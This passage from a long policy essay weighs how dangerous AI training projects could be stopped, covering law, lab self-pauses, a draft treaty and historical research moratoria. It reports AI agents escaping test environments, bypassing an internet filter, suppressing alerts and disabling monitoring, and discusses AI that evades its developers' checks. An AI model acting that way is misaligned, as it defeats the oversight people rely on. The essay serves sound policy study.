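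Officials can follow the rule without trying each measure in turn. They can prepare a court application while others are still talking to the developer, and drop it if the talks succeed. If they tried persuasion, a report, a request to the provider and an inspection one after another, and each took two weeks, the eight weeks would be over before a judge heard the case. If a hearing takes three weeks to arrange, they need to apply by the end of the fifth week, or sooner if the developer plans to connect the system to the internet before it is finished.

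### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

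These powers apply only in a limited way to a model in training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, a company that intends to sell a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes a "systemic risk". Officials may therefore hear about a large model before it is finished, and can ask how the company is managing the danger. But the explicit powers to restrict, withdraw and recall concern a model's availability on the market, and it is doubtful whether the Commission could use them to end a training run. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might not have been subject to any of these powers, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

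The Act is even harder to apply to a lone developer. An individual can count as a provider, but only by putting a model on the EU market. The developer has probably built on somebody else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $2.7 million at the rental prices used earlier. Kimi K2.5 was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission would have to designate it as a systemic risk before the stricter duties applied to its makers.

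### California's suit against OpenAI

An older kind of law applies earlier in development. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests models, including unreleased ones. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how closely it watched them.

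IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims. One is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm of testing this way outweighs its social value. No court had ruled on either claim when the suit was reported.

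California wants an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, restitution, and disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to YAC News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face AI agent attack* (2026). OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities Bonta named, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half a percent of what GPT-5 probably cost to train. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but the injunction is likely to matter more.

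Bonta is seeking a narrower order than a general halt. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes an order that would make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, and Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* mentions monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Such an order is close to the least restrictive means, because OpenAI could continue its research once it had fixed its testing.

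OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri points to the reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is weaker than Bank Mellat's, since the state can point to a specific attack by OpenAI's own agents. But other companies have also reported incidents, and an order that covered only OpenAI would leave their testing unchanged.

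The dispute also shows how compulsory inspection can fail. Bonta opened a formal investigation and issued a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent with his office. The investigation did produce new information, since YAC News reports that OpenAI told the state of about three times as many losses of control as the 27 it had disclosed publicly. But the lawsuit came four months after Hugging Face announced the attack, which is twice as long as the lone developer needs.

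#### A request for a complete freeze

Four nonprofit groups went much further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that they want the court to ban each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* (Legal Reader) says the injunction would also forbid work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight.

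The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' own statements. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also cite a California law that bars developers from claiming as a defense that an AI acted autonomously. These are strong grounds for requiring safeguards but weaker grounds for a freeze, because an executive's forecast for the whole industry is not evidence that a particular company's next model will be dangerous.

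Unlike the state, the groups must also have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a requirement that a 2004 ballot measure imposed on private parties. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation's loss can include staff time it diverted to fight the practice it is challenging, so the case may survive.

It would be hard to write a court order for a freeze because the judge would need a way to decide which of two models is more capable. A limit on compute would not be enough, since GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth of the estimated training compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. A freeze on five American companies would also leave foreign rivals free to continue. The delay alone might justify a freeze, but a judge would have to weigh a few extra months against the enormous cost to the companies and their customers.

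Congress could write a general rule more easily than a judge could, but it has not done so. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails. She adds that Congress may now act because Democrats won control of it in November. For now, an American who wants to report a dangerous project has no federal AI regulator with clear power to halt it. Bonta's office has asked anyone with information relevant to its case against OpenAI to come forward.

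### When developers stop themselves

AI companies have sometimes halted their own work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. For two weeks, it stopped the training that prepares its latest models for release. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had also kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

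OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on September 20 and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* says the company stopped that run, then announced a much wider pause in training, testing and running its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

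These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work quickly when its own staff are alarmed, but much weaker evidence that the public can rely on companies to stop in time. OpenAI acted after its agents had already got out, and it decided for itself how much to pause and when to resume. The trouble also continued. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

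Anthropic had meanwhile dropped a broader promise, made in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

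The change is easier to defend than it looks, because if one company pauses alone, others can take its place, and the most careful developer may fall behind. But if every company reasons this way, none will stop, even if all would prefer a general halt. Anthropic gave up less when it paused in the summer, because the pause covered only some training environments. Companies may well stop a risky experiment on their own, but a long halt to their main work probably needs a rule that also binds their competitors.

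### A draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a rule for the whole world in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids anyone to build superintelligence until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

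Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so the limits apply to computing power. The costs in the table use the same rental prices as before.

| Training | Rule in the draft | Approximate rental bill |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to $14,000 |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, for a new model | Allowed only with approval and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
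| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, for a new model | Banned | Above $1.4 million |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned | Above $140,000 |

All four models compared earlier, including Kimi K2.5, took more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could exempt things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. If the efficiency of algorithms kept tripling each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because otherwise the authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers.

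#### Checking that countries comply

The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and keep large groups of them in monitored buildings. Outside those buildings, nobody could link more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in eight weeks and take about five years to reach 10²⁴, which would give inspectors a long time to notice.

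Anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to submit the code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could pause a run that showed worrying behaviour. In an emergency, its head could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

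Research is harder to monitor than chips because a new idea can fit on a sheet of paper. The draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers, on the assumption that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The system is therefore most likely to fail through a secret breakthrough by a small group.

#### Article XII and the risk of war

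If someone breaks the rules openly, countries would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project, which Article XII of the draft calls "protective actions". In practice, these could mean sabotage or even a military strike. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Article XI sets out a procedure for settling disputes, which is meant to make unnecessary protective actions less common.

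One objection is that the attackers could be wrong about what is happening inside the building. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. The draft makes such errors more dangerous, because it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. This presumption spares inspectors from proving intent and may be reasonable grounds for an inspection, but it is a poor basis for a bombing, since a company might exceed 10²⁴ FLOP merely to make a better translation program.

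A strike may also fail. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. AI developers could also continue their work in secret after a strike. Against a country with nuclear weapons, a strike might start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, so the threat would be credible mainly against weak countries. Superintelligence is most likely to be built in the United States or China, and no one could safely bomb either.

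A treaty does not bind countries that have not signed it, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Attacking a data centre that might produce something dangerous in several years would be even further from meeting the *Caroline* test than attacking the eight-week project.

Supporters can reply that refusing to enforce the ban also risks catastrophe. Suppose the agreement would remove 80% of a 10% risk of extinction, and enforcing it would add a 1% risk of an equally terrible war. The agreement would then reduce the total risk by seven percentage points. But if the risk of extinction were only 1%, the agreement would remove 0.8 points and enforcement would add 1, so the total risk would rise. People who disagree about enforcement therefore often disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

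Another objection is that governments would abuse powers to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly near. If it is a century away, the world would accept decades of surveillance to prevent something that was not imminent. Vetoes for the United States and China would also let each country protect its own projects.

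A workable agreement would at least separate inspection from force. Countries could agree now to share information and inspect large training runs, and leave military action to the existing law on self-defence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the full agreement doesn't exist yet, so they propose starting with transparency and building up to it in stages.

### Choosing the means for each case

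No treaty will be in place in time to stop the lone developer. The outside researchers should keep asking for access, offer to protect any secrets, and tell the compute provider their specific concerns in the first week. The provider can then compare its logs with the developer's announcement. If the developer is renting only a few chips and sending out almost no data, the provider can leave the account open and keep monitoring it. If the logs show heavy use and unexplained traffic, the provider should suspend the risky run, save the data and give the developer a quick way to appeal.

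If the provider refuses to act, a public authority could ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. In California a judge can grant one urgently, even before hearing the other side, and must then normally hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason. That fits within eight weeks. Evidence would be the difficulty, because the developer's opponents, unlike Bonta, cannot point to an attack that has happened. A judge would probably refuse the order without the logs. If the order is granted, it should cover the run itself and apply to any provider, so that the developer can't rent other machines. Seizure would make sense only if the developer disobeyed the order, and prosecution would then be for the disobedience.

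If the company with a thousand staff owns its machines, nobody else can switch them off. Its employees can refuse to start the training run or take their evidence to the authorities. A court order is more likely to work against the company than against an individual, because the company has more to lose. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, the European Commission can demand documents and may be able to keep the finished model off that market.

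Compulsory inspection is unnecessary when a developer publishes everything, and suspending the developer's account would not slow people who already have copies. Persuading the developer to hold back the next version is worth trying because it takes little effort, and the websites that host the files can be asked to take them down. A court order would be worth seeking only if the unpublished part of the work were both dangerous and hard for others to complete.

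## What precedent a stop sets

If a judge halted the lone developer's run, the order might end within weeks, but other officials and developers would remember it. Some opponents of preemptive stops worry more about this precedent than about the developer. They argue that if one person's forecast can justify a stop, then anyone's can, and that forecasts of disaster are easy to find.

The argument has a logical, a causal and a behavioural version, which need different evidence.

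In the logical version, officials must treat like cases alike, so if one sincere forecast of catastrophe was enough to stop this developer, another person's sincere forecast is enough to stop someone else. One can test this without historical evidence by checking which harmless projects the reason given for the stop also covers. If one expert's forecast of a 10% risk justified a stop, officials could close the whole field, since many specialists in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave forecasts at least that high.

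The causal version is a prediction that officials who have stopped one project will stop the next on weaker evidence or for a smaller danger. The spread of preparatory offences suggests that legislators sometimes behave like this. Good evidence for the prediction would be a series of stops in which later ones build on earlier ones, reach further and have no better explanation than the precedent. A series alone proves little, because officials ought to act when they learn of a new danger.

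According to the behavioural version, researchers who expect a stop will hide their work, move it abroad or avoid asking colleagues for advice. The evidence would be a drop in disclosure after a stop, which is hard to measure because nobody can count well-hidden projects. Even a modest effect could outweigh the benefit of a stop. Suppose outsiders can examine 15 dangerous projects and would find the fault in 10 of them. If a harsh stop prevents one disaster but leads 6 of the 15 developers to hide, outsiders will find only about 6 faults and miss about 4 that they would otherwise have found.

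Leaving a dangerous project alone also sets a precedent. If the lone developer turns inspectors away and nothing happens, everyone learns that refusing an inspection works, and the next developer can demand the same treatment. Most failures to act go unnoticed, unlike a court order, which is public. But this developer has made a public announcement, so people would notice if officials did nothing.

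### A pause that scientists chose

The 1974 moratorium on gene splicing arose partly because researchers used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

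The letter came from a committee of the National Academy of Sciences that could not compel anyone to pause. The committee admitted that it was judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. The pause had no fixed end date, but it was to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The letter also asked for an international meeting early the next year.

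Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The roughly 150 scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 let most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

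Later events give the causal version a little support. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than the scientists had and imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. But the council let the work resume in early 1977, after a panel of residents had studied it.

The logical version is weak here because the letter described particular experiments and explained what was unknown about each. It did not claim that any worried person may stop any experiment. Some signers were also giving up work they wanted to do, which is a reason to take their forecast more seriously than one from a rival or a stranger.

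### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's accuracy. Officials asked for deletions, the editors refused, and the government went to court before the article appeared.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, first temporarily on March 9 and then by a preliminary injunction on March 26. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts disclosing data about nuclear weapons. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

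He decided the case on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would be a mistake that someone could correct later, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear annihilation.

A judge could use the same reasoning to stop the lone developer, so the logical version of the argument is strong here. Almost any restriction is easier to undo than human extinction, so "disparity of risk" used alone would favour whoever predicts the worst outcome, however thin the evidence. Besides a prediction, Warren had sworn statements from weapons scientists and a law that Congress had passed 25 years earlier, but he added that an injunction would have been justified even without the law. *‘Born Classified’ (Goodale, 1979)*, a lawyer's commentary published that week, noted that the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. On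 that theory, people could break the law by publishing something they had worked out for themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, including recombinant DNA, and urged the two sides to settle out of court. Warren offered them a panel of five mediators who would report in ten days. They did not agree to it, and he issued the injunction.

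The injunction failed. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter from an amateur with a diagram and a list of the bomb's main components, and the government dropped its case. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-bomb case*. The magazine's editors claimed in The Progressive that the attempt to suppress the article had revealed far more technical information than the article contained. They had an interest in saying so, but other people had clearly searched for the secret because the government wanted to hide it. An order against the lone developer could likewise lead sympathisers to copy the system and spread it.

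Judges do not seem to have become more willing to block publication since this case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* still describes it as one of the few American decisions to block a story before publication. In 2020 a federal judge refused to block a memoir by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, partly because many copies were already in circulation. American courts start with a strong presumption against censorship before publication, which has probably kept other judges from following the 1979 ruling. AI projects have no comparable protection, except perhaps when an order to stop one would forbid publishing code.

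### Pauses in bird flu research

Officials went further over H5N1, a dangerous strain of bird flu. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, had altered the virus so that it spread among ferrets. On January 20, 2012, they and other flu researchers, 39 in all, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that could make the virus spread more easily among mammals.

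Researchers partly modelled their pause in H5N1 studies on the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). The pause was only partly voluntary, since Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers feared a government ban. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded both studies, said researchers were worried about a moratorium with no end date. Michael Osterholm, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, thought 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan.

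In October three of the organisers argued publicly for ending the pause (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*). The researchers ended it themselves after about a year. Their letter *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* argued that the benefits outweighed the risks because such a virus might also emerge in nature. That may be right, but the people who decided it was safe to resume were the ones who wanted to do the experiments.

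The US government imposed the next pause on October 17, 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The U.S. government (2014) allowed six months for expert advice and three for writing a policy, and aimed to finish within a year. The pause lasted 38 months, until officials introduced case-by-case review on December 19, 2017, as NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explains. It was never a complete halt. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quotes Francis Collins, then head of NIH, as saying that the agency had kept funding some of these experiments.

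Kawaoka came close to stating the causal version himself when he told NPR that the first pause had already led to new regulations and that nothing would satisfy critics who wanted "zero risk".

Later events partly support him. A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. One day earlier, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. It has no end date, though officials must review it at least every four years. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for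 up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

A 60-day pause on one virus thus came before an indefinite funding ban on a whole class of research. The Covid-19 pandemic and a bitter dispute over whether it began in a laboratory came in between, so governments might have gone just as far without the 2012 pause. Officials also loosened the rules in 2017, which does not fit a simple slide from one stop to a broader one. The record is much better evidence that temporary stops outlast their planned end than it is for the causal version.

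### The gene-edited babies

Nobody stopped He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, before he edited a gene in embryos to make babies resistant to HIV, a change that their descendants could inherit. He met the first couples in June 2017. The news broke on November 26, 2018, a month after twin girls were born. The Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) notes that China's government ordered his team to halt on November 29. By then, a second woman was pregnant. Officials later seized his records and the remaining edited embryos, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison.

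Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, reports that He's publicist listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected what he was doing. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent at least half an hour telling He why he was wrong, then assumed he had talked him out of it. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello warned that He was risking a child's health and asked not to hear any more about it, but Choi and Marchione (2019) found in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* that Mello stayed on as an adviser to one of He's companies. Greely (2019) names seven academics who had hints or direct knowledge of the work and did not report it.

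Some of the scientists who stayed silent about He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment later said they had been unsure what he intended (Kofler, 2019, *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*). They also had no obvious place to take their concerns. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude et al., 2020) proposed creating one.

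He Jiankui's secrecy is weak evidence for the behavioural version, because no earlier stop had driven him into hiding. He confided in people who might help him and kept the work from those who might object in public. Cohen reports better evidence that restrictions move work elsewhere. He Jiankui considered basing a company in Thailand, where he expected looser rules. He also discussed opening a clinic with John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who had performed another disputed procedure in Mexico because the United States did not allow it.

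The rules were also unclear. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies had said that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it called "necessarily vague". He later claimed to have met all the criteria. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine, blames scientific leaders for failing to draw a clear line. Alta Charo, who served on the committee, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped He. They could both be right, since a clear ban might not have stopped He but would have given the five dozen people who knew about his work a definite violation to report.

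The case partly supports the reply that inaction sets a precedent. Each time a colleague objected and then did nothing, He learned that he could continue. His example also attracted at least one would-be imitator. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in June 2019 that he was considering implanting edited embryos, though he planned to seek official approval.

### The call not to build mirror bacteria

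The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems might not recognise them and predators might not be able to digest them. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked researchers not to create such bacteria and funders not to pay for them. No one has made any yet. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the scientists had worked towards mirror life before changing their minds, and that the group believes nobody is pursuing mirror bacteria now.

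The call gained official support quickly. In February 2026 the World Health Organization explained the danger and recommended clear limits on self-replicating mirror organisms while useful work on mirror molecules continued (ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life*, 2026). ECOticias also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium and that two private funders have said they will not pay for such organisms. In July 2026 the US government issued a new gain-of-function policy that bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, though it mentions them only in a footnote.

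Officials banned funding for mirror life 19 months after scientists called for a ban. This is weak evidence that one ban leads to broader ones, because the scientists had wanted a ban on exactly these organisms. A ban on mirror proteins, which may make longer-lasting drugs, would be stronger evidence. The scientists' call has also been easy to follow, because nobody had to abandon a nearly finished project. That may change, since the UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

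### What the cases have in common

| Stop | Who decided | What it covered | Planned end | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Two types of experiment | Once the hazards were better understood | About 7 months, longer for some work |
| *The Progressive*, 1979 | A federal judge | One magazine's article | Final ruling | Over 6 months |
| H5N1, 2012 | Scientists, fearing a ban | One type of experiment | 60 days | About a year |
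| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US government | New federal funding for work on three groups of virus | Under a year | 38 months |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | Chinese government | One team | None announced | No known end |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Scientists, later joined by funders and the US government | One type of organism | None | Continuing |

Scientists complied with voluntary pauses when few of them wanted to do the forbidden work and they had plenty of other research to do. Governments could impose stops on less willing people, but the 2014 pause lasted more than three times as long as planned. General rules set better precedents than orders against named people, because other researchers could see what was forbidden and why. The orders against *The Progressive* and He's team both came late and involved much official secrecy. These cases are famous, however, and a pause that began and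 ended without controversy would be much less likely to appear among them.

### Where AI is different

AI companies have far more revenue at stake than the biologists of 1974 had, so voluntary pauses are harder to arrange. Governments can also halt much biological research by withholding the grants that pay for it, but the lone developer and the large AI companies don't depend on grants. Even the 2026 policy leaves privately funded biology to later measures, and it does not generally forbid purely computational work.

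A small AI project is easier to hide than a biological one. He Jiankui needed embryos, a clinic and willing parents, which is partly why so many people knew about his work. The lone developer needs rented machines and could copy the finished system to another country within hours. The behavioural version is therefore more worrying for small AI projects than for biological ones. It is less worrying for a company that trains frontier models, because thousands of chips and a large electricity bill are hard to hide.

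The biologists could also name the experiments they feared, but a general rule for AI has to use a substitute, such as computing power. Any substitute will cover some harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, which makes the logical version harder to answer.

In one respect, AI development is easier to stop fairly than a pregnancy or a living culture, which can't be paused and resumed. A developer can save a training run and continue it later with little loss except time.

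### What would make the precedent tolerable

To be tolerable, a stop should start from a rule stated beforehand. A rule like "Stop any project that an expert fears" would allow nearly any project to be stopped. "Hold any run that gives an AI agent internet access until an inspector has checked its restrictions" is much narrower, and a developer can comply with it. No such rule exists in the invented case, so a judge would have to rely on general law, such as public nuisance. The judge could still limit the precedent by naming the facts that justified the order, such as unexplained traffic in the provider's logs, and by saying that the announcement alone would not have been enough.

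Officials should give their reasons in public, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell whether a later case resembles an earlier one. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the government classified an opinion that Warren later wrote in the *Progressive* case, so the defendants could not read it. Cohen reports that the Chinese investigators who accused He of forging documents published no proof. A court can keep the developer's code secret and still publish the test it applied and the kind of evidence it accepted.

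A time limit works only if the stop ends automatically and officials need fresh evidence to renew it. If they renew a 60-day stop with probability *p* each time, it lasts 60/(1 − *p*) days on average. If officials renew out of habit four times in five, the average stop lasts 300 days. If the need for new evidence cuts renewals to three in ten, the average falls to 86 days. But the lone developer could refuse every inspection and wait for the order to expire, so days on which the developer refuses access should not count toward the limit.

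An appeal has to go to somebody who did not make the original decision, and it has to be quick. Under the 2014 pause, only the head of the agency that funded a project could exempt it. The appeal in the *Progressive* case did not reach oral argument until September, nearly six months after the injunction. A developer who expects to finish in eight weeks needs a ruling within days.

The state should also compensate developers when it stops a project that turns out to be harmless. American federal courts normally make a party that asks for a preliminary injunction put up money in case the injunction proves wrongful, but they exempt the federal government. Having to pay compensation would give officials a reason to check the evidence first and give developers less reason to hide.

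Compensation could attract bluffers who announce a dangerous system in the hope of being paid to stop. To prevent this, the state could pay only documented costs, such as rent for idle machines, and nothing for delays caused by refusing an inspection. The bill would then be small for a lone developer, but for the company with a thousand staff it could reach many millions of dollars, enough to deter a small agency from ordering a stop it should order. The money should therefore come from a national fund instead of the agency's own budget, even though this weakens the agency's incentive to be careful.

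## Whether outside scrutiny catches dangerous mistakes

If outsiders could find a dangerous fault in the lone developer's system and persuade the developer to fix it, nobody would need to order the project stopped. Supporters of open research think this would happen often. They argue that more people would look for faults, that outsiders have no stake in the project's success, and that developers take more care when others can see their work.

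Members of LessWrong debated this in 2011, in a thread called *Self-improving AGI*. The original poster favoured secrecy, believing that most people would never consent to a self-improving AI. The poster thought researchers from many countries should build one together and tell the public that it was only about as clever as a person. A commenter replied that almost all code contains mistakes and that fewer survive when more people read it. For this reason, cryptographers distrust any system whose design is secret.

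The commenter also worried that secrecy could keep warnings from reaching other teams. If one secret team learns that a promising method produces an AI that only seems friendly, other teams may keep using the method.

The comparison with cryptography is only partly convincing. Anyone who breaks a cipher can prove it by reading a secret message, but there is no comparably clear test of whether an AI system has the aims its developer intended.

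Medicine offers some evidence that disclosure changes behaviour. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease, all funded by one American institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 did. Other practices changed too, but the drop is large enough to suggest that some researchers had been choosing whichever results made the treatment look good. This is good evidence that researchers report more honestly when they are observed, but weaker evidence that they run safer experiments.

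### Kokotajlo's argument against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a much fuller case against secrecy in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* in April 2025. He thinks a company may well train AGI before 2030 and hide it for months. He guessed that companies were typically announcing new capabilities three to nine months after developing them. They would have reasons to wait longer with AGI, because announcing it might cause a public backlash or lead the government to shut the project down. He expects them to tell the White House, because a president who knew the secret would see a whistleblower as a traitor.

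A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If engineers proposed retraining the system so that people could follow its reasoning, this would take time and money and make the system less capable. The executives and officials would be tempted to decide that a system which seemed to behave well was probably fine.

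Kokotajlo separates ordinary alignment failures, which engineers can usually find and repair, from failures that lead a system to stop its developers from noticing and fixing them. A single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its developers, and he expects hurried, largely automated research to produce several. He concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge think is aligned. This conclusion is an informed guess, since the rough probabilities he gives in a footnote add up to 95% and include categories missing from his list.

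Secrecy would worry him even if alignment succeeded, because a tiny group would have unprecedented power. Its members might use the system to take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders, if they feared being tried for earlier reckless decisions, might be tempted to ask the system how to avoid a trial.

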